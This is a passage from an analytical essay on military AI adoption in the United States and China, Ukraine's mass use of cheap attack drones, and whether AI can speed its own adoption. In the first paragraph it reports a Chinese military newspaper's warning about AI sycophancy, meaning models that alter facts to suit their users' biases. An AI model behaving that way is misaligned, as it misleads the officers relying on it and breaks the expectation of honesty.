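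In China, the main trust problem is between leaders and officers. Probasco and colleagues think the military wants AI's help with decisions partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. A writer for War on the Rocks, who studied more than 145,000 articles from the Chinese military's newspaper, attributes both Xi Jinping's purges of commanders and the turn to AI to the same distrust. But AI may not correct a commander's bad judgment. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper called for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. An officer who fears his superiors may be especially willing to accept a flattering answer.

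Both countries are still working out how AI should change the way they fight. The United States ordered every military service to appoint someone to develop tactics and AI together, and it may cut funding for exercises that make no serious use of AI. NBR describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect for China. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) found that many Chinese military decision-makers have begun to recognize that integrating AI will be hard and might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

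The United States is ahead of China in documented military use of AI. Its Maven program, which finds objects in drone and satellite images, dates from 2017. The United States also used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Many of the Chinese scholars covered in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* worried that their military was behind in developing and fielding AI, but they were writing between 2020 and 2022. Neither country has published evidence that AI makes its units fight better.

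### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best counterexample to the claim that new military technology favors rich states with strong industries. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's income per person was about a third of Russia's, and it had a small navy and an aging air force. Ukrainian volunteers began by buying consumer drones and attaching grenades to them. By 2023 both armies were using small racing-style drones that pilots steer into targets by video link.

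Drone production grew very quickly. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, at roughly $550 each. President Vladimir Putin said Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024.

In early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment, and that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's attack drones never reached their targets. If 70% fail, each hit costs about $1,800, and destroying a tank that takes five hits costs only about $9,000 in drones.

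The drones forced both armies to reorganize. Vehicles could no longer gather near the front, so soldiers attacked in groups of a few men, on foot or on motorcycles. Supplies moved at night or on small ground robots. A drone team needed a pilot, someone to watch the wider area and a technician to prepare the explosives. It also had to change radio frequencies often to avoid jamming. Ukrainian brigades formed their own drone companies and then battalions. The government began to award units points for filmed hits, and units could exchange these points for more drones.

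Each side copied the other's ideas within months, though the dates are approximate because both tested most of these things earlier:

| Change | First | Other side | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack drones in quantity | Russia, September 2022 | Ukraine, early 2024 | About 16 months |
| Small attack drones in quantity | Ukraine, early 2023 | Russia, late 2023 | 6 to 9 months |
| Drones steered through fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't stop | Russia, mid-2024 | Ukraine, early 2025 | 6 to 9 months |
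| Separate branch of the armed forces for drones | Ukraine, June 2024 | Russia, November 2025 | 17 months |

New types of small drone spread faster than the new form of organization did, as one would expect from Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity. But the last row exaggerates the difference, because Russia set up Rubicon, an elite drone center, in August 2024, only two months after Ukraine's new branch started work.

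### Does cheap precision spread power?

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, argued in 2016 that small, smart and cheap weapons would give minor states and even armed groups abilities that only great powers used to have. Horowitz has since described a new era of "precise mass", in which many countries can afford accurate weapons in large numbers. Events outside Ukraine support both arguments. From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen used drones and missiles to drive many container ships away from the Red Sea. The US military copied the Shahed, the cheap long-range drone that Iran had supplied to Russia, and sent its version to the Middle East in December 2025.

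Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in a 2018 War on the Rocks article that a drone in a conventional war is one part of a network that also includes satellites, ships, ground stations and many skilled people, so a better drone adds little if another part is poor. In 2022 they and three colleagues studied recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not closed the gap between strong and weak armed forces. Drones did well mainly against forces that had poor air defenses or used them badly.

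The brothers were thinking mostly of large drones that have to survive against modern defenses. Ukraine avoided that difficulty by using expendable drones. These didn't need stealth coatings or perfect software, and Ukraine could replace a failed design within weeks. Hammes and Horowitz were closer to the truth about the cost of the weapon itself.

But drone warfare in Ukraine also had the hidden requirements the Gillis describe. The country had many programmers and an old aerospace industry. Its allies supplied money and intelligence, and its units relied on the American company SpaceX for satellite internet. Both the Ukrainian and Russian armies also depended on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. A poorer state without such help would have found it much harder to build and use millions of drones.

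Dependence on Chinese parts also affects who gains most. If winning wars depends on having more drones, the biggest manufacturer has an advantage, and China dominates the market for small drones. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that in 2021 the Chinese military identified swarms as an area where it could aim to surpass the United States, although its drone technology as a whole was inferior.

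Cheap drones have mainly helped countries and armed groups resist stronger enemies close to home. They helped Ukraine slow a much larger army's advance but not drive it out, and Russia soon made them in similar numbers. Small drones have short ranges, so they do little for a state that wants to fight across an ocean. That still takes ships, aircraft and bases, which few countries can afford.

### Can AI remove the obstacles itself?

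AI can already do some of the work of adopting AI, including some of the engineering, whereas electricity could not train electricians or redesign a navy's chain of command. The long delay that Ding and Dafoe describe might therefore not apply to AI.

There is some evidence for this. The Department of War says that more than 1.6 million people, over half of its personnel, have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and that in six months they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents and cut many tasks from months to days. Chinese military researchers have used American models to help build their own. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which the researchers trained systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

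Ukraine provides a clearer example. Hitting a moving vehicle with a drone takes a skilled pilot when the video link is jammed. Software can now lock on to a target and steer the drone for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. This lets an army get more hits from pilots with less training. The software has to be trained on examples, and by the end of 2024 a Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone footage, which a country at peace can't easily match.

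The American figures are weaker evidence. They count people who have used the platform rather than measure what their units can now do, and they come from the department that promotes it. Some of the work also has little to do with combat. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use.

Many of the obstacles are also decisions that people have to make. An AI can draft a contract or organize an office's data, but an official has to sign the contract and the office has to agree to release the data. Suppose a new targeting tool takes 24 months to reach the troops: eight to write the software, six to agree on a contract, six to test the tool and four to train people. If AI cuts only the first step, to one month, the total is still 17 months. To bring it down to nine, the other three steps would have to take half as long.

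AI could shorten some of those steps by running simulated tests or tutoring soldiers. But a simulation is only as good as the data behind it, and the military would still have to try the tool in realistic conditions. If commanders need experience to judge an AI's plan, a military that uses AI to make up for inexperienced commanders could have nobody able to notice the AI's mistakes. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems would raise the risk of miscalculation.

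War can remove organizational obstacles that AI can't. Ukraine changed its rules and units quickly under threat, as the US Navy did after Guadalcanal. The American strategy's "wartime approach" is an attempt to create the same urgency in peacetime.

If AI does make adoption much faster for everyone, it could help the country with the best models more than its rivals. In the earlier example, slow purchasing left the American unit with a model 24 months behind the frontier, while the Chinese unit's was 14 months behind. If both purchasing delays shrank by 90%, the American model would be about two and a half months behind and the Chinese one almost nine, so the American unit would have the better model.
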